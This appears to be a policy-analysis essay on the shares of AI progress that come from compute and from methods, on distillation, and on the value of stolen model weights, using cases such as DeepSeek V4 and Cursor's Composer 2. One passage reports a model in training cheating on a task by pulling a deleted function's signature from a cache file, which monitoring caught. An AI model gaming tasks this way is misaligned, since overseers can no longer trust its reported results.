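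The estimates are too imprecise to use for the companies that matter most here. OpenAI's estimated company effect is equivalent to having about ten times as much compute, but the 95 per cent range runs from a fifth as much to more than 500 times as much. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are no more precise.

The compute term also includes know-how. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep chip utilisation steady as clusters grow. From outside, a company whose engineers do this seems to have bought more chips without improving its methods. The regression would count Meta's work on restarting failed replicas as compute, although a newcomer with the same 100,000 GPUs and a clumsier recovery system could not have used them.

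The top line of the table also depends on one doubtful number. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the researchers used an outside website's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the speed of Olmo 3's pretraining and $2 per chip-hour, that much compute would cost almost $6 billion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) assumes that GPT-4.5's pretraining cost about $200 million, and suggests in a note that it could be close to $500 million. At the same speed and price, those sums would buy roughly 1.4 to 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If β stays at 0.79, compute then explains 70 to 80 per cent of the rise instead of more than 100 per cent.

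That is still most of the rise. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any of the website's estimates, and compute remained the main cause of frontier progress. The same was true on a set of competition mathematics problems, though shared methods had a larger effect there, equivalent to 11 times the compute instead of 7.5.

The age of the data is a bigger problem. The researchers left out reasoning models because they did not know how much compute those models use while answering. When they added ten as a check, they found that frontier progress depended less on compute. Reasoning models have since become the frontier, so the study describes a period that was ending when its data ended.

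### Anthropic's account of 2026

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, seems to contradict the study. Kaplan argues that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

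Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories slow down together by agreeing on limits for pretraining loss. In his reply, Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks. A lower loss means better predictions of text, but the two companies measure it on different data, so it can only be compared between models from the same company.

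| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5, the model at the top of the MIT data, had the best pretraining of the four but scored 12 points below o3. The difference came after pretraining, partly from extra compute for reinforcement learning and partly from knowing how to use that compute.

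Only Anthropic can provide its own training figures, and it has a policy position to defend. It wants regulators to look beyond the size of single runs and to lower the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, but the lower threshold would cover more of its own models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also acknowledged that revealing the figure hurts the company competitively. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he cannot see their figures.

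"Most" allows for important exceptions. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one participant notes that the figure reportedly includes post-training, which makes it more impressive. Vladimir Nesov replies that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above 10²⁶, and guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The MIT study and Kaplan conflict less than they seem to, because Kaplan considers more uses of compute. The study measures the compute in each model's own training run. Kaplan also makes a claim about training runs, but he adds that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

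At Olmo 3's speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 74 million H100-hours, or about $150 million at $2 an hour. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for chips and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone. The run would cost about 1.5 per cent of that. Serving customers takes up a large part of the rest. But a laboratory that can afford thousands of experiments will find better methods sooner than one that can't, so Anthropic's algorithmic progress is partly a result of its spending on compute.

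The accounts also cover different years and different models. Suppose that methods improve by a factor e each year and training compute grows by a factor c. The share of progress that comes from methods is then

share = log e / (log e + log c)

The answer depends heavily on which models are used to measure c. Compute for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but those runs often did not produce the best models. Epoch AI calculated in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which means their compute grew by a factor of at most 1.55 a year.

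| Yearly gain from better methods | Share of progress if compute grows 5× a year | Share if it grows 1.55× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | 33% | 65% |
| 3× | 41% | 71% |
| 6× | 53% | 80% |
| 10× | 59% | 84% |

With the right-hand column, Kaplan's description already fits the years before 2026. The MIT study finds the opposite mainly because it takes GPT-4.5 as the frontier and assigns it 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Its estimate of shared progress in methods is quite ordinary. A factor of 7.5 between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last comes to about 3.5 times a year. (Even that is rough, because the study found no further gain between the second period and the third.)

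### How fast methods improve

The rates in the left-hand column come from different kinds of evidence. The threefold figure is the estimate for 2012 to 2023 that RAND's researchers used. The sixfold one comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who had to find a way of comparing models that never took the same tests. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and assumed that

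score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent and α_b determines how steep it is. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. By fitting this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they put everything on one scale. Given the training compute of each model, they could then estimate how much less compute a fixed level of capability needed each year.

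Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The author's best guess is about 10, but he would not be surprised by anything from 2 to 50. The estimates are uncertain because most models' training compute has to be guessed, no benchmark stays useful long enough to show a trend, and the usual method assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Dropping that assumption could lower one well-known estimate by up to a factor of nine. None of the estimates fully captures progress in post-training.

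A more basic difficulty is that it's unclear what counts as "methods". GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if methods become 10 times as efficient each year, V3's should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs don't look that different. Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain comes from better data, including synthetic data and distillation. If so, a large part of the lead comes from data mixtures and filters that laboratories keep secret, and from data they can buy, such as expert-written examples. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data.

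Some methods also save more compute at larger scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older kind of network, the LSTM, in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, equivalent to 2.2 times a year, though nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near that size to check. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the same effect with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves a tenth of the compute in a small run but three-quarters of it in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

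If a method helps only in large runs, a group with few chips gains little from stealing or copying it, and may even reject it after testing it on a small model. In that case, know-how and compute aren't separate parts of the lead, because a follower needs the compute to get much benefit from the know-how.

### Three models and the 10²⁶ mark

The rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per weight per token can be used to compare the compute behind models from very different developers. For mixture-of-experts models, the calculation includes only the weights active for each token.

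| Training run | Active weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at Olmo 3's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $14 million |
| The 10²⁶ mark | – | – | 10²⁶ | $150 million |

Each row takes roughly ten times as much compute as the one above. The first two rows count only pretraining, while Anthropic's figure reportedly includes post-training, so the real gap between V4-Pro and the mark is somewhat smaller. The costs are for H100s at $2 an hour and exclude all experiments.

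V4-Pro allows a rough test of how much of a follower's lag is due to compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor g each year, a developer with equally good methods but k times less compute should trail by

lag in months = 12 × log k / log g

With a tenfold shortage of compute (k = 10), the lag is about 8 months if methods improve sixfold and compute grows fivefold each year (g = 30). It is about 12 months if compute for the best models grows only 1.55-fold a year. The US government's testers found V4 about 8 months behind, so a tenfold shortage would be enough to explain the whole delay without any missing know-how.

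This calculation is sensitive to k, which nobody outside the companies knows. Kaplan says many Claude models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the models V4 competed with used only three times its compute, the slower growth rate predicts a lag of six months, and inferior methods could account for the other two months. DeepSeek may also have made up for some shortage of compute by training on the outputs of other companies' models. But the test doesn't support the idea that DeepSeek trails mainly because it lacks the leaders' know-how.

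### Inventing, copying and distilling

A follower that can't get more chips has to make better use of the ones it has. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined three ways for a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute to do this. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

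Inventing better methods is the only one of the three that could put a follower ahead. A shortage of compute may encourage invention, because risky ideas cost less to try in small runs, and DeepSeek has invented several methods that others now use. But testing an idea at scale takes compute, and leading laboratories use most of theirs for experiments. They also pay more, around $350,000 a year for a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore expects the richer companies to invent faster.

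Copying takes fewer resources than inventing, and the race to reproduce o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, shows that it can work well. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that o1 took about ten times as much, though the o1 figure is speculative. However, the leading labs also read DeepSeek's papers and can apply what they learn to larger runs.

Distillation is different because it mostly helps developers who are behind. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that it can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, and by much more on narrow ones. Olmo 3, whose training included some distillation, came close to the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, which suggests a rough upper limit of sixfold on the reduction from distillation in that case. Distillation can also require little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough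 to distil R1's reasoning, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Claude.

The savings from distillation have limits. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9 per cent on a standard mathematics test, not far below R1's 97.3. The gap was much wider on competition problems, where it scored 28.9 against R1's 79.8, and on GPQA's science questions, where it scored 33.8 against 71.5. Distilled models also tend to do worse on factual recall and on tests their developers did not target, which may partly explain why V4 looked so much weaker on unpublished tests. A model that has to act over many steps also needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts, so its developer still has to build and run a system for that training.

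Epoch AI's overall guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several times without closing it.

How much Chinese developers depend on distillation is now politically disputed. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs before three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in September 2026, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. In the same article, an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

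Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter. The second view fits what is known about V4 somewhat better, because distillation does not produce compressed attention, a new optimiser set-up or a stable training run of 33 trillion tokens. But distillation helps most in post-training, where the leaders have recently made most of their gains.

### Rich laboratories that fell short and newcomers that caught up

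Companies that had plenty of compute or know-how but less of the other provide another kind of evidence. Meta is the best example of a company whose results did not match its compute. It had trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and no company has published more about keeping large clusters running. Its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, was among the few models to use more than three times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI notes that it did not clearly beat the best rival models on benchmarks. Meta spent heavily on hiring, which suggests it believed it lacked more than chips, and the leaders of its newly staffed laboratory then reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth. Since Meta knew how to operate a large cluster, the weakness probably lay in its choices of design, data or post-training.

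OpenAI had a milder version of the same problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out in the same week of February 2025. In a note quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, said Anthropic had told him that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. GPT-4.5 probably cost hundreds of millions. On Ho and colleagues' scale, Sonnet scored 2.22 with extended reasoning, and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. The comparison slightly favors Sonnet because it used extra compute to answer, but its reasoning method made up for a roughly tenfold difference in training cost.

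Even a leading lab can have more compute than it knows how to use, as OpenAI did for at least a few months when it developed GPT-5. It trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and got a better model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new post-training methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance by a factor of ten. Applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 should have produced an even better one, but that would have taken experiments, training tasks and time that OpenAI did not have.

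xAI shows how far money can go in the other direction. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 had the same score on Ho and colleagues' scale as OpenAI's o3 (2.51). GPT-5 scored 2.65 a month later, a difference worth about three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. No developer discussed so far had come so close to the frontier so soon after starting. But xAI is weak evidence that newcomers no longer need veterans, because it began with researchers from Google, OpenAI and other established laboratories.

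Training Grok 4 cost xAI around $500 million, and Epoch AI considers both Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size. A reader commenting on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that later developers matched Grok and Llama with far less compute because training those models had wasted so much of it. Matching GPT, Claude or Gemini with less compute is much harder, the reader argues, because their makers had already removed most of the waste. A developer that measures its progress against an inefficient model will therefore overestimate how much it has learned.

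A well-funded follower can mostly make up for missing know-how by using more compute. Suppose a state's engineers are ten times less efficient than Anthropic's and want a model that Anthropic could train with 10²⁶ FLOP. They would need 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost about $1.5 billion instead of $150 million. A state could afford that, but the run would occupy 100,000 H100s for ten months even if nothing failed, and inexperienced operators lose the most time on clusters of that size.

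## What stolen weights add for someone who already has the recipes

A state facing a $1.5 billion training run might prefer to steal a model that Anthropic has already trained. It could then skip pretraining and use its chips to improve the stolen model. The benefit would depend on the chips and people it already had, and on how quickly better models came out.

### From a product to a research tool

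RAND's 2024 study argued that a model's weights contain the results of all the hard work of training. A rival trying to reproduce GPT-4's weights would have needed the data, the improvements in method, and thousands of GPU-years of computing, for which RAND gave a reported cost of $78 million. With a stolen copy, the rival would have needed only the architecture and some chips. On this argument, the weights are valuable because they are a finished product that a thief can run without restrictions.

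Later writers place more emphasis on how weights help research, but they disagree about how much they help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some training methods more valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots helpful. A thief who learned it before publication could have improved every model they trained afterwards, even though they would have had no model to run at first.

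Banerjee doubts that the weights of a released model are worth much. A thief without many chips could not undercut the developer's prices. Another state might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but it has less reason to when free open-weight models are only months behind. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, such as a hypothetical one that makes it five times as fast. Delaney and Acharya likewise argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that a follower who wants to reach the frontier would have to steal a model before its release. They compare such a model to a researcher who never tires.

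### Composer 2 and its borrowed base

The best evidence of what a ready-made model is worth to its holder comes from a lawful case. In March 2026 Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, released a coding model called Composer 2. It did not at first disclose that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer found the name within hours by looking at the editor's network traffic. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's reply, in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and confirmed that Cursor had access through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models.

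The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why Cursor chose K2.5 over two other Chinese models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. K2.5 scored highest on factual questions about coding, with 83.2 per cent against 79.2 and 68.9. DeepSeek's model was better at predicting Cursor's own code, so the decision also depended on how efficiently K2.5 ran on Cursor's systems. The team ignored tests of how well each model worked as a coding agent, because reinforcement learning changes that ability so much.

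Cursor then continued pretraining on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real sessions in its editor. According to a Cursor executive cited by VentureBeat, the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. Training a model with K2.5's 32 billion active weights on 15.5 trillion tokens, the amount Moonshot reported for Kimi K2, would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If K2.5 took at least that much, Cursor's own share was at least 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro.

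The borrowed weights therefore saved Cursor a fairly modest amount of compute, but much more time and know-how. Federico Cassano, who led the research, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that if Cursor had learned to pretrain first, customers would have waited a very long time for a useful model. Somebody else's weights let Cursor learn the stages of training in reverse order. It began with the last stage, reinforcement learning, for its first Composer model and added continued pretraining for Composer 2.

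Cursor still needed many people, a lot of computing power, realistic tasks and outside help. The report names 54 contributors. Cassano says the company has "tens of thousands of GPUs, not millions", and the run used four clusters that were far apart. Cursor had its users' sessions as a guide to realistic tasks, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks spent several months helping with the infrastructure.

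Some of the problems Cursor ran into would have been hard to foresee. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another updates the weights. Tiny rounding differences between the two can send a token to different experts, so the update changes an expert that had no part in the answer. Cursor's software records which experts the first program chose and makes the second use nearly all of the same ones. Cursor also found that a faster but slightly less exact way of dividing numbers made training diverge after roughly a hundred steps. It has published both lessons, so other teams can learn from them.

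### Successor or specialist

Whether Composer 2 counts as a successor depends on how much more it can do than K2.5. The table gives Cursor's results on three sets of coding tests, all from its own runs except Opus's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from a public leaderboard.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
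| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 66.5 |

The 25-point gain on CursorBench overstates Composer 2's improvement, because the tasks come from the work of Cursor's own engineers and the model had practised with the same tools. Moonshot measured K2.5 at 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual with its own software, so much of the improvement there may come from learning to use Cursor's software. The gain on Terminal-Bench is more convincing because it is large even compared with Moonshot's own figure of 50.8.

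So Composer 2 is a successor to K2.5 in software engineering, but as a general model it is better described as a specialised version, which is also Cursor's term. Cassano says the aim was to give all of the model's capacity to one task, and the published results cover only coding. K2.5 accepts images and video, but Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on the same checkpoint in May, takes only text, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor may have chosen to limit the product to text, or the model may have lost the ability to handle images and video, and people outside Cursor can't easily tell which.

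A thief who started from a frontier model would probably gain less from further training than Cursor did. Cursor started with K2.5, which was 22 points behind Opus 4.6 on CursorBench, and trained it into Composer 2, which finished 3 points ahead. Most of that gain brought the model to a level that other developers had already reached by similar training. Opus's weights already reflect such training, so a thief who stole them would have to find improvements that Anthropic had missed.

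Cursor's next steps also suggest that a borrowed base has limits. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute was Cursor's own. That is about 5.7 times the compute that went into the base, up from 3 times two months earlier. The model came third on an independent index of coding agents. But on the day it was released, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced that the company was training a much larger model from scratch with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, using ten times the compute.

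That model appeared in July as Grok 4.5. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* describes a new pretrained base, further training on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, and a deliberately broader mixture. Accounts of the number of GPUs vary. The Chinese technology site 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026) reported that Cursor's chief executive spoke of more than 100,000, while Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* quotes SpaceXAI as saying tens of thousands. Musk called the model "Opus-class", and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that Opus had until recently been Anthropic's top family. Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor's announcement (2026) describes access to SpaceX's GPUs as the main benefit. Cursor needed a new base, a partner that had pretrained several models, and far more chips to move from a specialist model to a general one near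 the frontier.

### A teacher without usage limits

Someone who holds the weights can also distil the model. Paying customers can too, but they often see only a summary of its reasoning, and the company can close their accounts. Someone with the weights sees all the reasoning and the probability of every possible next token. DeepSeek needed such probabilities when it trained V4 to imitate its own specialist models.

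Generating the training data for distillation would be cheap. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, the 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1's reasoning would cost about $20,000, and 100 billion would cost $500,000. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* warns that Chinese developers could distil unreleased American models into smaller, cheaper ones.

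A thief who can already run the stolen model gains less from distilling it than it seems, because a student that falls short of its teacher is useful mainly for costing less to run. The main exception is a laboratory with a good model of its own, which could transfer some of the stolen model's skills to a design its engineers already understand, without having to adopt the stolen one.

### The stolen model as an engineer

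The barrier argument depends on the assumptions that the weights do not contain the know-how and that a thief cannot get it elsewhere soon enough to be useful. A stolen model that can do engineering work weakens both. The weights still do not contain the recipe, but the thief can use the model to help work one out.

Companies already use one model to build the next. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes how engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested a practice environment for that problem. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that built a software product without writing any code by hand. It took five months, an estimated tenth of the usual time. Both companies sell the tools they praise, but they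 are clearly using them this way.

Much of this help is also for sale, so stealing the weights adds only three things that a customer cannot buy. The first is access to a model that its developer has not released. The second is freedom from the developer's rules, such as Anthropic's attempt to stop rivals from using Fable 5 to help train frontier models. The third is the ability to run the model privately, which matters mostly to a secret programme that could hardly send its training code to an American company's servers.

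The copies have to run on something, however. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 13 H100s before it does any work. One such set can serve several engineers at once, but a laboratory that wants thousands of agents working around the clock has to take chips away from experiments. Greenblatt's formula for research speed gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If the model makes researchers four times as productive and its copies occupy a share f of the chips,

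speedup = 4^0.55 × (1 − f)^0.45

With a tenth of the chips running copies of the stolen model, research goes about 2.0 times as fast as before the theft. With half of them it goes 1.6 times as fast, and with nine-tenths it slows to 0.8 times the original speed. The leading laboratory faces the same trade-off but has more chips to divide.

The stolen model would also come without its developer's records. When Claude traced the crashing jobs at Anthropic, it could inspect the company's own cluster. In *Harness Engineering*, a talk on his team's methods, Lopopolo says that an agent can't reliably follow a team's standards if nobody has written them down. A thief could give the model DeepSeek's reports, Marin's logs and Hugging Face's playbook, which may well be enough to repeat an older result. At the frontier, the useful records are the leading laboratory's notes on what it tried last month,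 which are stored separately from the weights.

Google seems to have the kind of model Banerjee describes as an exception, one trained on its developer's internal documents. Delaney and Acharya mention Gemini for Google, an assistant for the company's engineers that Google trained on proprietary data and uses only internally. The premise that weights do not contain the know-how is partly false for a model like this.

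The thief also needs people who can tell when the model has cheated. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor gave it tasks that required rebuilding a deleted feature. In one case, the model extracted the deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor noticed because its monitoring tools looked for such behavior. A team that relied on the stolen model to design its tests might not have noticed for a long time.

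### Weights of an unfamiliar design

Cursor already knew K2.5's design, and Fireworks already knew how to run it. A thief might not know either. RAND thought this a small obstacle because an architecture is harder to protect than the weights, since it is very compact and many employees have to know it. Someone who got the weights might therefore get the design as well.

A thief who gets the weights without a description of the model's design has to infer the design. The tensors' names and sizes reveal much of it, but not everything. For DeepSeek's V4, they would show that a layer has 384 experts, but not that the router picks six of them or that DeepSeek caps certain values at 10. Engineers can test a guess by checking how well the model predicts ordinary text. With ten unknown settings and four plausible values for each, 40 trials are enough if every correct guess improves the predictions.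 If the output stays meaningless until all ten are right, they might have to try up to about a million combinations (4¹⁰). Conventional designs are closer to the first case, and truly new ones may be closer to the second.

*How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* raises the possibility that thieves would end up with an inferior "bizarro model". If the model had been released, they could check by comparing their copy's scores with the published ones. Thieves would most want an unreleased model, but it would have no published scores, so they might never learn that their copy was damaged.

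In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dzhulgakov explains that small numerical differences seldom matter when people use a model but can ruin reinforcement learning, where the signal is very weak. A reconstruction that answers questions well may therefore fail when somebody tries to train it further. Even a known design can be a poor starting point for this. VentureBeat mentions that OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a reputation among developers for losing abilities under heavy reinforcement learning, though it gives no test results.

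The stolen model loses value with every month spent on such problems. Open-weight models match a frontier model about four to eight months after its release, and after that the theft provides little that a free download would not. Taking the model three months before its release would extend this period to seven to eleven months. The leaders' models also keep improving. If the length of task they can handle continues to double every four months, eight months after the theft they can handle tasks four times as long as the stolen model can. A second theft would start the period again with a newer model, but Banerjee expects laboratories to tighten their security after the first, so the thief may get only one chance.

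### Four kinds of holder

How much all this matters depends heavily on the number of chips. The table shows how long three clusters of H100s would take to match Cursor's own share of the training for Composer 2 (at least 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 6.7 million chip-hours at Olmo 3's speed).

| Chips | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6 years |
| 5,000 | 8 weeks |
| 100,000 | 3 days |

A small group with a hundred chips could run the stolen model, fine-tune it for a narrow purpose or distil it, but it could not train a successor. All three premises still hold for such a group. Recipes and AI help would teach it a good deal, but it could never practise on a large run. This hardly matters, because its shortage of chips would stop it well before its lack of know-how did.

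Composer 2 is a close parallel for a company with several thousand chips. The third premise no longer holds if the company wants a specialised version of an existing model, since published methods, open software and hired help are enough. It still holds for a new general model, which Cursor managed only with SpaceXAI. But such a company has little reason to use stolen weights. It can lawfully download a model like K2.5 and get help from a firm like Fireworks, whereas it would have to hide a stolen model from its suppliers and customers. Banerjee points out that a developer could train a secret phrase into its model and later use that phrase to recognise a copy on sale.

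A laboratory already near the frontier would gain the most from the stolen weights per chip. The third premise fails for most of what it needs, because it has its own engineers, data and records of earlier runs. The second premise still holds, so the leader's data mixtures and latest experiments would remain secret. But the laboratory could give the stolen model internal context that other thieves lack, and could judge the model's work. Its lag behind the leader might shrink by several months. If it has only a tenth of the leader's chips, though, the lag would probably grow again as the stolen model became outdated.

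A state-backed programme could combine these advantages. It could give the weights to its best domestic laboratory, assign more engineers to the work and try to steal documents as well as models. Delaney and Acharya worry most about this case. They argue that if China stole a system capable of automating AI research, its energy supply and willingness to build on a large scale could tip the balance of technological power. China would also need enough chips, which American export controls are meant to deny it. Each extra engineer and data centre would also make the programme harder to keep secret.

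For a state, the third premise now depends mainly on know-how gained through practice. Documents and a capable model can replace much of the knowledge that is withheld or unwritten, but the staff would still have to learn to run their own very large cluster, including dealing with faults that no other laboratory has recorded. A stolen model could help them learn faster. Nobody has published a test of how much faster, because the agents in public tests have worked on a few chips at a time.
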